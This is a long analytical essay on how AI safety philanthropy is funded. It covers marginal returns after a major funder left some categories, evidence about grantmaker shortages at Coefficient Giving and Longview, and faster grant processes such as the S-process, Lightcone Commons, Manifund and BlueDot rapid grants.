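Suppose a field has $100 million a year, split equally among 20 categories, and one funder supplies 75% of the money in each while other donors supply the rest. Returns are logarithmic, as Todd and Berger assumed, so halving a category's money doubles the value of its last dollar. That value starts at 1 in every category. The large funder then leaves one category and spreads the $3.75 million it was giving there, 5% of its budget, over the other 19.

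| Case | Money in the abandoned category | Bar there | Bar elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funder leaves | $5 million | 1 | 1 |
| After it leaves | $1.25 million | 4 | 0.96 |
| Other donors move in $1.5 million | $2.75 million | 1.8 | 0.98 |
| Other donors move in $3.75 million | $5 million | 1 | 1 |

The bar quadruples in the abandoned category and falls by 4% elsewhere. A donor who gave the next dollar to the abandoned category would therefore achieve about four times as much as the large funder did with its last one. The field's average bar, weighted by money, does not change, and totals alone would not show the shortage.

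In this example, other donors can close the gap by moving only 15% of their own money. If Todd's 25% is right and returns are logarithmic, a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher means that other donors had replaced roughly 10–60% of the missing money. Both of his figures are guesses, but they are consistent with a partial response.

One reason the response was only partial is that other donors had restrictions too. Open Philanthropy told applicants that each of the other philanthropists it advised gave far less than it did, and typically wanted to fund only a narrow subset of the grants it recommended. A donor who wants to fund university research will not fund a conservative think tank, however high the funding bar for think tanks rises. Coefficient Giving describes its traditional method as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money towards areas where an extra dollar does more good until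 it does equal good in each area. It can't move a donor's money into an area the donor has ruled out.

Tallinn was more flexible. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), his round was expected to distribute $19.86 million, up from an advance estimate of $5–15 million. Each recommender estimated how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender. The recommendations included about $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, $514,000 for Lightcone and $1.08 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They also included $2.8 million for the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, which Todd said were not receiving Open Philanthropy money. Together, these grants made up about a quarter of the total.

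In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi, a second recommender, also described a change in the supply of projects. In 2021 he found few great opportunities and enough money for all the good ones. In 2024 he found "an embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications and consistently better ones.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also simulated how it would have distributed an extra $5 million or $10 million, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation would have received nothing from the smaller sum and $180,000 from the larger. Lightcone is not listed. MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, would have received $220,000 or $440,000, although Open Philanthropy already supported it.

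This is what one would expect after a flexible donor has filled the worst gaps, so it is not strong evidence against a special shortage in the abandoned categories. Such a donor moves money until the last dollar does about as much good everywhere, so its next dollars go to a mixture of organisations. Todd described a gap between Tallinn's last dollar and Good Ventures' last dollar, which the simulation does not compare. He also warned that recommenders had thought less carefully about these extra amounts.

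### The estimate of two to five times

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then under its old name, gave a higher estimate in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It wrote that when outside donors asked for advice, it could typically recommend opportunities it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons but no calculation, so the range is best read as the staff's judgement.

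One reason was that Good Ventures declined to fund some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. The table above shows this mechanism.

Another was that some organisations need a wider range of donors. A right-of-centre group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source. If such a group limits Good Ventures to about half of its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

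This match is worth less than it seems, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Let *v* be the good a dollar does at the grantee, where Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1, and let *m* be the amount Good Ventures adds for each outside dollar. The outside dollar then achieves

*v* + *m*(*v* − 1)

With a one-to-one match, *m* is 1. If the grantee is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the outside dollar achieves 1 and the match adds nothing. If *v* is 1.5, the outside dollar achieves 2, and if *v* is 3, it achieves 5. This converts Todd's range into Open Philanthropy's, but probably by coincidence, because Good Ventures would not match donations to work it had decided not to fund.

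Open Philanthropy also argued that independent funders can correct its mistakes. It had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small pooled fund, had already been supporting some of that work. Open Philanthropy then increased its own technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The advantage outside donors get from funding work that a large funder has overlooked can therefore shrink quickly once that funder notices it.

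The last reason was that AI safety as a whole was underfunded. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate change work. Even if this shows that AI safety needs more money, it doesn't help explain the two-to-five ratio, because a general shortage also makes Good Ventures' dollars more valuable.

The comparison is also limited to opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff had picked out for a donor and the weakest grants Good Ventures was willing to make. Good Ventures' average grant could still have been better than anything on offer to a new donor, and a new donor who chose without good advice might not have done better than even those weakest grants.

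Open Philanthropy stood to benefit from a high figure. Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, wrote the post, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter (2025), and the post ends by inviting people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. In 2025 the partnerships team grew from two people to ten, and the money the organisation directed for donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million across all causes. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) had already described a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted.

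Its staff were also among the few people who could see both sets of grants, and the figure implied that their main client's last dollar did at most half as much good as a new donor's. They could have made the claim easier to check by publishing their internal ratings of the grants they recommended to outside donors alongside those of Good Ventures' marginal grants. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that outside donors had an advantage but to doubt its size.

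### Could Good Ventures have been right to leave?

Good Ventures could have been right to leave a category even if the work there was unusually cost-effective. Suppose $1 million in that category does as much good as $3 million of the foundation's marginal grants, a gain of $2 million. If the attention the foundation's leaders give the category could instead make $400 million of other grants 1% better, that would be worth $4 million, so they should leave. A donor with time to spare should still fund the category. On this account, Good Ventures' decision and Todd's advice to other donors were both sensible.

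Some of these areas may also have had few projects worth funding. In November 2024, Muehlhauser (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*) confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but denied that such work lacked money. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, and that his team had found only a few opportunities above its bar despite years of searching. If he was right, another donor's money would have added little until more good projects appeared.

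Habryka, who runs Lightcone and so had a stake, disagreed. He pointed out that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged. Anyone thinking of founding a conservative AI policy group therefore had a strong reason not to. Habryka also doubted that Muehlhauser's team knew most of the people who could do the work. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently found money for such projects.

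Under both accounts, a grantmaker would see few good proposals, so the small number Muehlhauser saw is not evidence for either over the other. A donor could have tested them by publicly committing, say, $10 million to right-of-centre AI policy for two years and counting how many strong new groups applied. The argument matters less for existing organisations that had lost a grant, since they did not need a founder.

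Independent funders can also make worse choices than the one they supplement. If a harmful project has a 5% chance of fooling any given funder, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five funders deciding independently will fund it. Lewars accepts that this is a serious problem, especially in AI safety, but thinks it is a reason to have a handful of professional funders who share their assessments. He runs an advisory firm for donors and tells readers to discount his view for that reason. Having several independent funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each of five funders has a 30% chance of missing a good project, all five will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. Adding funders is therefore most useful where mistaken grants waste money but do little damage.

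Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years, which was a reason to give early. Some of the gaps did narrow. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, supplying $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. His money could now reach projects through recommenders outside Coefficient Giving, which reduces the risk that one organisation's blind spots determine what gets funded. But the fund, which had depended on Tallinn alone in 2024, now got 46% of the round's money from the field's already dominant donor.

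## Too few grantmakers for the money, 2025 to 2026

Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures' main grantmaker, said it could not give money away fast enough, even for work that Good Ventures was happy to fund. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It still said a lack of staff time was the main thing stopping it from achieving more.

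### What the totals cover

Coefficient Giving's published totals don't all cover the same work, and the $351 million probably leaves out most policy grants. Coefficient Giving expected its whole catastrophic-risk division, which includes biosecurity and forecasting, to give over $500 million in 2025. The $351 million plus that year's $65 million for biosecurity comes to only $416 million. Adding the AI governance and policy team's 2025 grants, which a job advert copied by the site Jobera puts at over $140 million, brings the total to about $556 million. The division's figure was a forecast, though, and the categories may overlap.

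In May, Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion to AI and biosecurity together in 2026. By September it expected to give more than that through its AI portfolio alone, and it had already committed over $150 million to biosecurity. These figures are commitments, so a three-year grant can count in full in the year staff approve it. August's total is the amount grantmakers approved that month, and organisations will take much longer to spend it.

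Other funders were growing too. Most of their figures in the table come from the mid-2026 funder bulletin. Their 2026 figures are forecasts, except for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, which is the amount its main round recommended. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the totals cover |
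|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $30 million or less | over $60 million | $350 million | AI and nuclear weapons |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million | $35 million | $63 million | Mostly AI risk |
| Macroscopic Ventures | unknown | $30 million | $100 million | AI, perhaps other causes |
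| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250 million | AI safety, biosecurity, effects on young people |

The forecasts are rough. Longview's running total rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and the bulletin doubled that increase to forecast the full year. One large donor could make the second half very different. Adding up a column would also count some money twice.

Staff totals overstate the number of grantmakers. The bulletin lists 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and 13 at Longview, but many of them advise donors, manage teams or handle operations. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* counts six AI grantmakers going into 2026. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025, when the team was giving more than twice as much as all of Longview.

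### The technical team triples

That team provides the best evidence that a shortage of staff time was holding back grants. Mendel joined it in November 2024. A year later he reported in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that its headcount had tripled and its grants had roughly tripled. The team thought impact per dollar had stayed "about the same" for both its best and its marginal grants. It gave $40 million in 2024 and was on course for over $140 million in 2025. If it went from one investigator to three, the amount per investigator rose from $40 million to about $47 million.

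The figures fit a shortage of grantmakers better than a shortage of money or good projects. If money had been the limit, the new staff would have spent the same $40 million after more careful checks. A shortage of good projects would have left each person with less to fund, or led the team to accept weaker work. Mendel describes neither situation.

But a lot else changed that year. Good Ventures wanted to spend more, better AI models made safety research more productive, and the team published a large request for proposals. The team might have granted some of the extra $100 million even with fewer hires. The larger budget could also have led to the hiring, since a funder that plans to give more will usually recruit people to do it. Separating these effects would require a comparison with a similar team whose budget grew while its staff did not.

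Longview comes a little closer to that case. It more than doubled its giving in 2025, but it expanded its grantmaking teams late in the year, so the new staff can explain only part of the increase. New donors can raise an adviser's total quickly, and Longview's existing grantmakers may have been able to handle larger sums than before.

The claim about impact per dollar is less well supported than the claim about money. The people who chose the grants also rated them, and they did so before most of the research could have produced results. The effect of going from one investigator to three is also weak evidence of what a tenth investigator would add.

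A colleague's comment on Mendel's post explains how one person can make a difference better than the totals do, because it identifies the grants that depended on him. Mendel knew more than the rest of the team about theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He wrote those parts of the request for proposals, suggested improvements to applicants and started projects the colleague would not have thought of. He could also evaluate proposals in these areas faster and defend them with more confidence. The colleague believed the team would have made fewer and worse grants in these areas without him. The comment is still praise from a colleague in a recruitment thread.

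Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, gave a more mixed account. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the team back for a year or two. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If so, another grantmaker would have added little by only reading incoming proposals, but could have added much more by helping researchers design projects. Mendel says he spends most of his time trying to bring in better proposals.

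### How many grantmakers are there?

In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's governance team, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Including programme leaders and advisers would bring the number to 70 to 90. He had spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

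Hazell had regularly seen proposals that plausibly met the bar get rejected or delayed too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. His team had also paused its open call for governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking, and still had promising ideas for new projects it hadn't explored. This is direct testimony of a vetting shortage, but without a count of the rejected and delayed proposals, it's hard to know whether they would have used 5% of the team's budget or half of it.

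He also thought that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and check projects for them. If he is right, limited vetting capacity partly limits how much money is available, and a new grantmaker's value includes the donations they help attract as well as the existing money they help distribute.

In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage. Extrapolating from an older estimate, he put the number of people working full time on AI safety at about 1,400, and he assumed there were 50 grantmakers. That gives 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ordinary size. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and don't need grants. He expected a typical grantmaker to handle far more than three grants, especially since many grants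 are renewals.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Bringing in such people was one of the team's priorities. Abramovitch answered that the ratio must matter at some point, since a field with one grantmaker per researcher would clearly have too many grantmakers. He added that if there was so much money, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

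Abramovitch's ratio is less reassuring if the field has to grow. If it grew by half in a year, adding 700 people in new organisations of ten, 50 grantmakers would each have to help start 1.4 organisations. If each organisation took six months of a grantmaker's time, that would fill 70% of the year and leave about 16 weeks for renewals and ordinary proposals. If organisations mostly grow by hiring, with little help from funders, Abramovitch is right and 50 grantmakers should be plenty.

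### Muehlhauser's claim and Scott Alexander's objection

Muehlhauser's May 2026 post was a recruitment notice. He told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. In its general notice for the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving put the average at over $10 million per grantmaker but said many newcomers moved far more.

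The lower figure of $10 million per grantmaker seems too cautious for 2026, because giving away $1 billion at that rate would take 100 grantmakers, more than Hazell counted worldwide. The top of Muehlhauser's range can't be typical either, because ten new people moving $100 million each would account for a full year's budget.

The amount of money a grantmaker moves is also much larger than the value they add. If the money would otherwise wait a year, as Muehlhauser says, and would lose a fifth of its value by then, moving $30 million sooner adds $6 million in value. The figure could be far higher if the grantmaker starts something nobody else would have started, or if powerful AI arrives before the saved money is spent.

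The writer Scott Alexander asked in a comment how money could be idle when five good organisations could each absorb another $10 million. As quick examples, he named Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test AI systems; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires evaluators for a month or two, and they use common sense to move millions of dollars to groups like these, though some may not have six years' experience in AI safety. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and that if the work is too hard for such evaluators, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

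Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. One was that it wants to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, and money from other donors is scarcer. This is plausible for Alexander's examples, since another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. More donors or more grantmakers at other funders would solve this problem, but more staff at Coefficient Giving would not.

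Another reply was that the organisation's extra plans are worthwhile but fall below the funding bar. Refusing them can make sense even when money is unspent. Suppose a saved dollar will eventually do 1 unit of good, a dollar spent on the organisation's next project would do 0.8, and a dollar spent on a project that a new grantmaker could find would do 2. The funder should refuse the organisation's project and hire the grantmaker. This reply works only if the undiscovered projects are much better than the ones Alexander could name, and the evidence for that is mostly private.

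Muehlhauser also said that some organisations had only recently become able to use more money, and that his staff couldn't recheck every grantee every few months. This is a real vetting shortage, but it is odd to tolerate it, because rechecking grantees can be a good use of staff time. If a $10 million top-up takes 40 hours to check and does 20% more good than the same amount given to a grant that only just meets the funding bar, it gains the equivalent of $2 million, or $50,000 per hour of staff time. A new organisation that takes 500 hours to set up would have to gain more than $25 million to be a better use of that time. So either staff should do the top-ups first, or most top-ups barely beat the bar and the real obstacle is their quality.

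The remaining reason was that an organisation might already be in the queue for a renewal or expansion that nobody had time to investigate. The same arithmetic applies, and the length of the queue would be the most useful number Coefficient Giving could publish on this question. Another commenter, Larks, suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. Its evaluators could then take on the groups that were only waiting, and be careful with any that Coefficient Giving privately had doubts about. Muehlhauser said he had such doubts about some of the fund's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen differently.

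His best answer to Alexander's dilemma was that his team would probably spend most of the time it gained from the new hires on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas he believed that almost all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants were responses to applications. Part-time evaluators can therefore be useful even while Coefficient Giving lacks people for the slower work of strategy and active grantmaking.

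On Muehlhauser's fuller account, his team mainly lacked people to invent projects and find founders, though readers of the original post could easily have imagined piles of unread good proposals. He acknowledged that founders were scarce too. Aaron Scher, commenting in July, thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants. He argued that in that situation, the value of another grantmaker depends on whether active grantmaking works, and he had not seen enough evidence that it does. He would consider putting more money into ordinary training and recruitment instead.

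Existing staff probably handled most of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August, by making larger grants with shorter investigations and fewer approvals. Applications for its hiring round closed on 24 May, and a rejected applicant posted the email turning them down a month later, so people hired in that round can have had little part in the August commitments. Staffing had evidently been a limit, since more money went out once each grant took less staff time. But the amount one person could grant turned out to be quite flexible, which makes it less likely that one missing hire leaves $30 million unspent.

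### Why funders hire so few

Coefficient Giving told rejected applicants that over 1,500 people had applied. It had advertised "10+" jobs, so if it filled ten, it hired fewer than one applicant in 150. Yet it had extended the deadline because, Muehlhauser wrote, it didn't have enough applications. Some commenters found this insulting, and one accused organisations in the field of begging for applicants so that they could boast about how few they accepted.

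Funders can get many applications and still be short of grantmakers if few of the applicants can do the job. Mendel wrote that when he got his offer, he was the only candidate left. His team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. People who know the field well tend to be settled in their jobs, and some strong researchers lack other skills that grantmaking needs. Hazell added that a grantmaker influences how large sums are spent, and that a busy manager can't check a funding decision as easily as a draft paper. So funders are slow to hire and to give new people full authority.

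Some grantmaking posts require less experience than Alexander had supposed. He had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years of relevant work, but Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies, all of whom directed a lot of money within 18 months. Senior people are harder to find, and a team without them can't supervise many beginners.

That can justify a high bar for hiring even when money is unspent. Suppose an experienced grantmaker directs $50 million a year in grants, and a good new hire directs $30 million but takes up a fifth of the experienced person's time. The team then directs $20 million more a year. A weaker hire who directs $10 million and takes up 30% of that time reduces the team's total by $5 million. Robi Rahman replied that if the problem was a shortage of managers, Coefficient Giving should hire more of them. It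 was trying to, but it found managers the hardest people to recruit.

Mendel said his team would probably lower its bar slightly. He feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm, but accepted that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. Higher pay might also help. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, an advert from June 2026, offered base salaries of $120,000 to $240,000 or more. Even $240,000 is less than 1% of the $30 million Muehlhauser expected a newcomer to move, so a funder that believed his figure could afford to double the salary if that brought in one more suitable person.

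Some people who would make good grantmakers may never want to do it full time. One critic of Coefficient Giving's technical strategy had sent it a list of about ten people he thought should be grantmakers. Many didn't want to leave research but would have been interested in regranting. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, is designed for such part-time evaluators and pays them 2% of whatever donors allocate on their advice, so directing $10 million would earn an evaluator $200,000. Its developers' earlier tools had helped distribute over $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. That shows part-time evaluation can handle large sums, though Coefficient Giving committed more than three times as much in a single month.

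Almost everyone who has described the shortage was recruiting at the time. Mendel and Muehlhauser wrote to attract applicants, and Hazell was urging readers to become grantmakers as he moved to another funder, Astralis. 80,000 Hours repeats the claim in its career guide and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the author's former employer. These people know more than outsiders about what goes unfunded, and admitting that their own organisations leave good grants unmade is unflattering. Still, they mostly worked at or with the same funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. Scher also pointed out that nearly every organisation thinks it needs more capacity.

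Another commenter, Peter Slattery, suggested letting promising people, possibly including near-miss applicants, start by making very small grants, and giving the best of them larger budgets over time. Coefficient Giving could get better evidence by giving 20 of its near misses $500,000 each to grant and having its staff rate their choices without knowing who made them. The trial would cost $10 million, about 1% of its planned giving for 2026. If the near misses choose about as well as the staff, the hiring bar is too high.

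## How funders have tried to decide faster

A funder that is short of grantmakers can hire more of them or spend less time on each grant. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was doing both, and several smaller funders had handed decisions to part-time evaluators or to people with their own budgets. Funders that decide faster may miss something that a longer investigation would have revealed.

### When to stop investigating

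Suppose a project asks for $500,000. It has a 70% chance of doing as much good as $1 million of the funder's marginal grants, and otherwise it achieves nothing. If the funder pays without investigating, it gains 0.7 × $1 million − $500,000 = $200,000 on average. A perfect investigation would let it pay only if the project will succeed, for an average gain of 0.7 × $500,000 = $350,000. The investigation is therefore worth $150,000, and if it takes 40 hours, each hour is worth $3,750.

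The table repeats the calculation for other projects of the same size.

| Project | Gain if funded unseen | Gain with perfect investigation | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | $0 | $250,000 | $6,250 |
| 70% chance | $200,000 | $350,000 | $3,750 |
| 90% chance | $400,000 | $450,000 | $1,250 |
| 90% chance, but failure does $1 million of harm | $300,000 | $450,000 | $3,750 |

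The grantmaker has to compare these figures with the value of other uses of the same hour. In the earlier example, a newcomer who moves $30 million sooner adds $6 million of value a year, or about $3,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours. At that rate, the grantmaker should investigate the 70% project and fund the harmless 90% project straight away. Renewals and proposals from people with strong records often resemble the 90% project, because the funder has already seen their work. Unfamiliar applicants are usually closer to the top of the table. The grantmaker should also investigate projects that might do harm, even if they will probably succeed.

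The case for deciding quickly is stronger when projects lose value while they wait. If each project loses a tenth of its value during an investigation, a perfect investigation of the 70% project still gains $280,000, compared with $200,000 from paying at once. For the harmless 90% project, it gains $360,000, less than the $400,000 from paying at once, so investigating would be a mistake even if it took no staff time.

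Real investigations also miss things, and grantmakers usually learn the most in the first few hours. Suppose a grantmaker would catch half of the failures in the first 10 hours and the rest in the next 30. For the 70% project, each of the first 10 hours is then worth $7,500 and each later hour $2,500, so a grantmaker whose time is worth $3,000 an hour should stop after 10 hours.

### Coefficient Giving's shorter investigations

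In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving ran a project to speed up its grantmaking. It shortened investigations, required only one person besides the grantmaker to actively approve a typical grant, and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. Its investigations normally take one to three months, but it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after their first conversation. He will use the money to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

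Tsimerman has an outstanding record in mathematics, but that is weaker evidence that he can build an institute. Coefficient Giving limited the risk by making this an initial grant. Several people can also do a lot of checking in twelve days.

Careful checks are worth more for larger grants. For a $10 million project with the same odds as the harmless 90% one, a perfect investigation is worth $1 million, which would justify more than 300 hours at $3,000 each. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest in AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand rigorous alignment research. For grants this large, it makes sense to reduce delays while keeping most of the checking.

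Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, was easier to evaluate quickly because the grantmakers had years of its work to judge. It received a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four. But Epoch also plans to roughly triple its capacity and start new programmes, and its record is weaker evidence of how well that expansion will go.

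Requiring only one other approver also removes a safeguard. If each approver would notice a serious problem half the time, two working independently would miss a quarter of such problems and one would miss half. The difference is smaller if approvers rely on the grantmaker's account. Coefficient Giving made the change to leave decisions to the people who know most about the grant. Even the FTX Future Fund, which critics thought reckless, typically required two further approvals.

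### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the opinions of its part-time recommenders through the S-process, short for "simulation process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes in its announcement of that year's grants. With the additions the fund has made since, a round works like this:

1. An applicant fills in a form that also requests a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that a trusted person can make from a budget set aside for the purpose. Receiving one guarantees the applicant a place in the main round.
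2. The recommenders skim all the eligible applications and study some of them closely.
3. For each applicant they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve that gives the value of the first dollar and shows how the value of further dollars falls.
4. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn. At each turn it assigns some money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
5. The recommenders vote on what to discuss, argue about their evaluations and change their curves, and the algorithm runs again.
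6. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs, and can adjust the final grants.

For example, suppose recommender A directs $200,000 and recommender B directs $100,000, in steps of $100,000. They value each dollar as follows.

| Money | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 to project X | 10 | 8 |
| Second $100,000 to project X | 5 | 3 |
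| First $100,000 to project Y | 1 | 6 |

A goes first and funds X. B would also have funded X first, but now that X has money, B sees more value in funding Y. A then gives X another $100,000. Y gets funded even though A thinks little of it. A committee that needed both votes would probably have rejected it. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This helps unusual ideas get funded, but a harmful project also needs only one recommender's support. Recommenders who object can ask the fund to mark the grant publicly as controversial.

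The S-process takes little evaluator time per dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $14–28 million in its 2026 main round with 12 recommenders, six of them on two specialised tracks. If each worked the 30 hours the fund asked for, they would spend one hour for every $39,000 to $78,000 distributed. But the process is slow for applicants, who had to apply by 22 April for results expected in September. Speculation Grants get money to some applicants sooner, and the people who make them approved over $8 million in April and May.

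Zach, a recommender in that round, complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the 30 hours were unrealistic. The fund had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. It asked recommenders to score their interest in all of them in one hour, or about 18 seconds each, and to form opinions on at least 50. Even with no meetings, the other 29 hours would allow only 35 minutes for each of those 50. Zvi, who has taken part four times, also spent longer than 30 hours and still felt short of time.

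Zach also found that some recommenders' curves didn't match their beliefs, which matters because the algorithm turns the curves directly into grants. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after Zach objected. A commenter who thought he might be that recommender said the figure made more sense in context. Despite these errors, Zach guessed that the fund achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Zach also suggested a shorter application form, but the organiser replied that it would attract careless proposals that compete for evaluators' attention.

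The process is also poorly suited to active grantmaking. A commenter on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a recommender who serves for three months can't promise a founder money or spend a year building a field. Another commenter, who does active grantmaking in reproductive genetics, says each grant takes days to months of work, which is easily wasted without a reasonably firm budget.

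### Lightcone Commons' quarterly rounds

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a plan to run a faster version every three months. The application has four required sections, and the platform imports proposals from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations around 22 October 2026 and the next set in January 2027.

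Applications close two months before each set of recommendations, so someone who applies at a random time would wait three and a half months on average. The average wait for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly main round would be about 11 months, unless a Speculation Grant arrives first.

Each evaluator lists projects and amounts in the order they would fund them. Funders make similar lists but can include evaluators as well as projects. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while the other has $3 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying $25,000 and $75,000, and the larger funder adds the last $50,000. A funder could save money by hiding its interest and letting the other pay, but Zvi argues in *Introducing Lightcone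 Commons* that this would be obvious to everyone else.

Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours per round if they bring a trusted evaluator, about 10 hours if they choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 if they choose projects directly. Most of the time saved comes from trusting someone else's judgement. The evaluators' 2% fee gives them a reason to find projects that can use a lot of money, but they earn nothing for a warning that stops a grant. Other evaluators can criticise their recommendations, but nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant.

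For urgent projects, funders can give "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of that round's grant goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors therefore run out of money unless later rounds support enough of their choices. This may discourage them from backing projects that the evaluators would find too odd.

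### Small grants from Manifund and BlueDot

Because Manifund's regrantors decide alone, money can reach a grantee within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. In one of them, Joel Becker gave the researcher Rob Long $7,200 to study AI consciousness for five weeks when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has tested AI models for signs that their welfare might matter.

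Becker could move quickly because he already knew a lot about Long's work. Manifund wants regrantors to use their own networks, and says it would rather the researcher Evan Hubinger fund the people he mentors than the programme he mentors them through. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, treats a mentor's relationship with an applicant as a possible conflict of interest. Manifund publishes its regrantors' reasons, so outsiders can at least question their choices.

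Publishing the reasons for a grant can also spread one person's mistake to other funders. After Hubinger funded Timaeus, a new AI safety research group, two other regrantors added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, so the three had not judged the group independently.

Fast funders also risk adverse selection, which here means attracting projects that more careful funders have turned down. Suppose 70% of projects are good, and a careful funder rejects 20% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Only 37% of the rejected projects are good. If these projects resemble the $500,000 proposal above, funding one without evaluating it loses $130,000 on average, so a fast funder should ask who has already rejected a project and why. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, considered this risk before giving $60,000 to a blogging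 fellowship and concluded that other funders had simply overlooked it.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has the quickest process for small sums. According to its *Rapid Grants*, people can apply for up to $20,000 in about 15 minutes and usually get a decision within five days. It has awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200. If a grant of that size has a 70% chance of doing twice as much good as it costs, a perfect investigation is worth less than $1,000, or about 20 minutes of staff time at $3,000 an hour. BlueDot also favours people who have taken or taught its courses, so its staff may already know something about them.

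BlueDot Impact's early rapid grants were smaller still. *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 of them, mostly for computing time and access to AI models. BlueDot takes longer over bigger requests, and its *Grants* gives a decision time of about four weeks for new organisations that want $20,000 to $200,000.

### AI tools for reading applications

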